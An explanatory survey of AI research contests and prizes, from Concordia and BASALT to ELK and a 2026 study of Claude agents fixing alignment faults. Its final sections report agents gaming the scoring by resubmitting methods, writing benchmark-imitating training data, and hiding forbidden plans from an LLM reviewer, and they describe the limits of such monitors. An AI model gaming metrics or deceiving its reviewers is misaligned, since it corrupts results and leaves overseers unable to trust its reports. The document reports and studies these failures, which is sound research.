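Teams practised on public scenes and received scores. The final used 14 new scenes with different places, times and numbers of players, and unfamiliar partners. In some scenes, copies of the entry made up most of the group, while in others the entry joined a group of unfamiliar players. A few scenes included partners who offered no real chance to cooperate, which would expose an agent that had only learned to be agreeable.

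Only five of the 25 teams' agents clearly beat a reference agent that the organisers called the rational agent. The average score was 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1. Several entrants said their agents had done markedly better during development, and Smith and colleagues think the agents may have overfitted to the practice scenes. The entrants' reports don't include a measured gap, so we can't tell from them how large the drop was. But they contrast with the tiny gaps in most Kaggle contests, where the hidden data comes from the same pool as the public data.

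Smith and colleagues ranked the entries with Elo and three methods from voting theory, and the same three agents led under all four. In BASALT 2021, by contrast, changing the scoring formula moved the winner to fourth.

Before the contest, the organisers had also labelled each scene with the abilities they expected it to require. Scenes that called for persuasion, negotiation or coordination lowered the average agent's expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. Because the labels came first, this is better evidence than an explanation devised after seeing the results. The drop may still have more to do with Gemma 2, which sometimes produced irrelevant text, than with how the teams designed their agents.

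Concordia kept its final scenes secret, but they were new versions of the same five situations, so an agent tuned for haggling could still benefit from that tuning. Hiding whole kinds of task would test agents more thoroughly, but entrants need some chance of success. BASALT's leading agents of 2021 could not read a description of an unfamiliar task, while an agent built on a language model can at least read it and try.

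Each edition also needs new scenes, because entrants can practise on the old ones once they are public. A contest can be worth this effort for other reasons. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest* lists building a community of researchers as its main goal and a report on agent designs as its second.

### Asking for ideas or test cases

Some contests ask only for ideas. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit founded by Paul Christiano, offered prizes for ideas on eliciting latent knowledge, or getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people can't check. In the centre's standard example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. A thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. The system may have detected that the diamond is gone. But if people trained it on answers that looked right to them, it may have learned to report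 what someone watching the video would believe.

Entrants proposed ways to train a system to answer honestly, and the centre's researchers tried to think of a situation in which each proposal would fail. Of the 197 proposals they received, they gave 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and another 24 honourable mentions worth $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. None solved the problem, and the centre published counterexamples to the main types of winning idea.

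This contest had no score to raise, so nobody could win it with a clever script. The lack of a score also means that nobody can rerun the entries on a later model to check the judges' choices. The awards rest on a few experts' opinions about a thought experiment. That may be the best available approach for a problem at such an early stage, and it resembles the prize Shieber proposed for artificial intelligence.

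The Inverse Scaling Prize of 2022 and 2023 offered up to $250,000 for tests on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones, although models usually improve as they grow. For example, when asked for a sentence that starts "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends with "heavy", larger models were more likely to write "fonder", because they knew the proverb better. Eleven of the submitted tests won the smallest prize, $5,000 each, and none won either of the two larger prizes.

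Most of the eleven trends did not last. Jason Wei and colleagues at Google tried the tasks on models trained with five times as much computing. Scores still declined steadily on only four tasks. On six, they fell up to a certain model size and then rose, and on the last one larger models did better. OpenAI later reported that GPT-4 had reversed the trend on one of the tasks. These reversals aren't very surprising, because entrants had searched for tasks on which the models of 2022 got worse with size, and the decline would not necessarily continue in later models.

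Still, anyone with a new model could run the tasks and find this out, which is an advantage over a prize for ideas. The entries also remained usable as tests after the original finding mostly no longer held.

### Better tests and fuller comparisons

Organisers can learn more from ordinary contests by choosing test items carefully. *How to Host a Data Competition* (Anderson-Cook, Myers and colleagues, 2019) describes a US government contest on finding radioactive material from a moving vehicle. The simulator that produced the data at first covered only one stretch of street. Entrants would have learned to search that street, so the developers rebuilt the simulator to produce many different streets.

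Anderson-Cook and colleagues also warn against items that everybody gets right or everybody gets wrong. In the simplest case, where one known factor determines difficulty, the most informative test sets half its items at a level where an entry succeeds about 18 percent of the time and half at a level where it succeeds about 82 percent of the time. BASALT's house task was far from these levels in 2021, when every agent did badly on it.

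Baselines influence both what people build and how organisers measure it. In 2021 BASALT gave entrants one baseline, the cloned agent, and all but about five teams simply modified or extended it. Milani and colleagues recommend supplying several different baselines to give entrants working examples of what the organisers hope to see. A preference-learning baseline in 2022 might have saved KABasalt much of the time it spent getting software to work together.

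Diamond's 2021 open track came with three baselines: a script, a script with behavioural cloning, and a script with reinforcement learning. If an entry beats the plain script but not the script with cloning, its learning method probably added little.

An ablation, which retests an entry with one part removed, gives more direct evidence. Testing GoUp without its building scripts, for instance, would have shown how much of its lead came from them. KAIROS did an ablation after its 2021 win, and organisers could require one of every prize winner. At 2022 prices, judging a stripped-down version of each of the three winners would have cost about $5,250, close to the $5,000 the advisers gave out in research prizes. Ablations seem a better use of the money than those prizes, although the teams would also have had to build the extra versions.

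Rerunning the judging does little to separate close entries. In 2021, KAIROS led Obsidian by 0.06, with an uncertainty of about 0.5 in that gap. To make the gap twice its uncertainty, the organisers would have had to reduce the uncertainty to 0.03. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so they would have needed about 280 times as many. Declaring a tie would have taken much less work.

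### AI agents as entrants

AI agents can now enter many contests themselves. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *MLE-bench*, turned 75 old Kaggle contests into a test of this. An agent received each contest's description and data, and had 24 hours and one graphics card to produce an entry. It then earned whatever medal its score would have won on the private leaderboard. The best agent, OpenAI's o1-preview in a framework designed for Kaggle contests, reached medal level in 16.9 percent of them. This is now only a historical baseline, since the models are two years old and current agents are far more capable. (Chan Jun Shern, one of the researchers, had co-written the report on the first BASALT contest as an independent participant.)

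Old contests are harder to police because people have published solutions to them. Chan and colleagues compared each agent's code with 50 public solutions and disqualified anything more than 60 percent similar. They also used a language model to check the agents' logs for other rule-breaking, such as writing down answers without training a model.

Agents now do research as well as engineering. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave teams of five Claude agents one fault in a language model to fix, such as deception or sycophancy, here meaning giving in to a user's mistaken belief. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, and had about 30 minutes on one processor to train a small open model with it. The agents shared their results and a leaderboard, and could continue for up to 48 hours. This was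 in effect a small research contest with rules much like Diamond's, including fixed computing resources and a ban on test data.

Three to five benchmarks measured each fault. On each one, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The overall score was the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed, so one low share pulls it down. For example, shares of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.02 have an ordinary average of 0.34 but a geometric mean of 0.17. An uneven entry, like KAIROS's in 2021, would do badly under this rule.

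Chen and colleagues checked whether the gains held elsewhere. For all ten faults, the top method on the leaderboard also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. These methods also did better in almost every comparison using Petri, a tool that holds simulated conversations with a model to provoke bad behaviour. Petri is the cleanest of these tests because the researchers had used the unseen benchmark to help choose which methods to test further. When the agents tuned their methods on only one benchmark, the result did not generalise.

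These results are encouraging but have some limits. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive long further training on other tasks, and they checked for side effects only in mathematics, general knowledge and instruction following. In another experiment, a Claude agent trained an early version of a slightly more capable Claude model to a score of 65 percent on a Petri audit, compared with 72 percent for the released version. But the agent had been working to improve that same score, so the result is weaker evidence about whether the gain would hold on other measures.

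Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. After about six hours of searching on average, the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults the researchers had tackled. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference. The comparison favored the agents, which could try about 150 methods and keep the highest-scoring one, while the researchers never saw a result. People entering an idea prize are usually in the same position as the researchers.

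Chen and colleagues also tried something close to a research prize by accepting only methods that a language model rated as sufficiently novel. The agents produced more unusual methods, and these scored at least as well on the benchmarks. In the Petri conversations, though, the novel method was much better for one fault and worse for the other.

### What a high score shows once engineering is cheap

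Chen and colleagues put the cost of each agent at $4 an hour, so five agents cost about $960 for 48 hours, not counting the graphics processors. They paid people $150 an hour, so a single human idea could cost $1,200. When agents can write and test scripts for a few dollars an hour, the BASALT organiser's argument that scripts take too much work to be worthwhile is much weaker. In a contest with open rules and known tasks, a high score would mainly show that somebody had run enough attempts.

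Luck also matters more when it is easy to make extra attempts. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those 39 an agent had resubmitted the same method, hoping for a better score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Companies that test many equally good variants on Chatbot Arena get the same benefit. Other agents wrote training data that imitated the benchmarks, and some hid a forbidden plan from the reviewer, but none of those attempts reached the top three.

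But agents make strict rules easier to enforce. A language model read the code for every method before the method ran, a job that had taken Diamond's committee more hours than expected. The model rejected methods that used forbidden data, and another monitor checked that the written description matched the code. However, these reviewers were the same kind of model as the agents they reviewed, and the 2.4 percent figure includes only the cheating they caught.

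None of this helps much with work that can't be scored reliably. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that alignment research includes many vague tasks that are hard to supervise, so automated work could contain serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. The results would look convincing, so people would be wrongly confident in them. Chen and colleagues accept that their findings may not extend to such work.

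They also point out that agents have nothing to improve against when a fault is too new or too rare to have a benchmark. This makes contests for test cases more attractive than they were in 2022. If people find a new way models fail and show how to measure it, agents can try hundreds of fixes within days. The organisers would still need to keep some of the new tests hidden to find out whether the fixes work.
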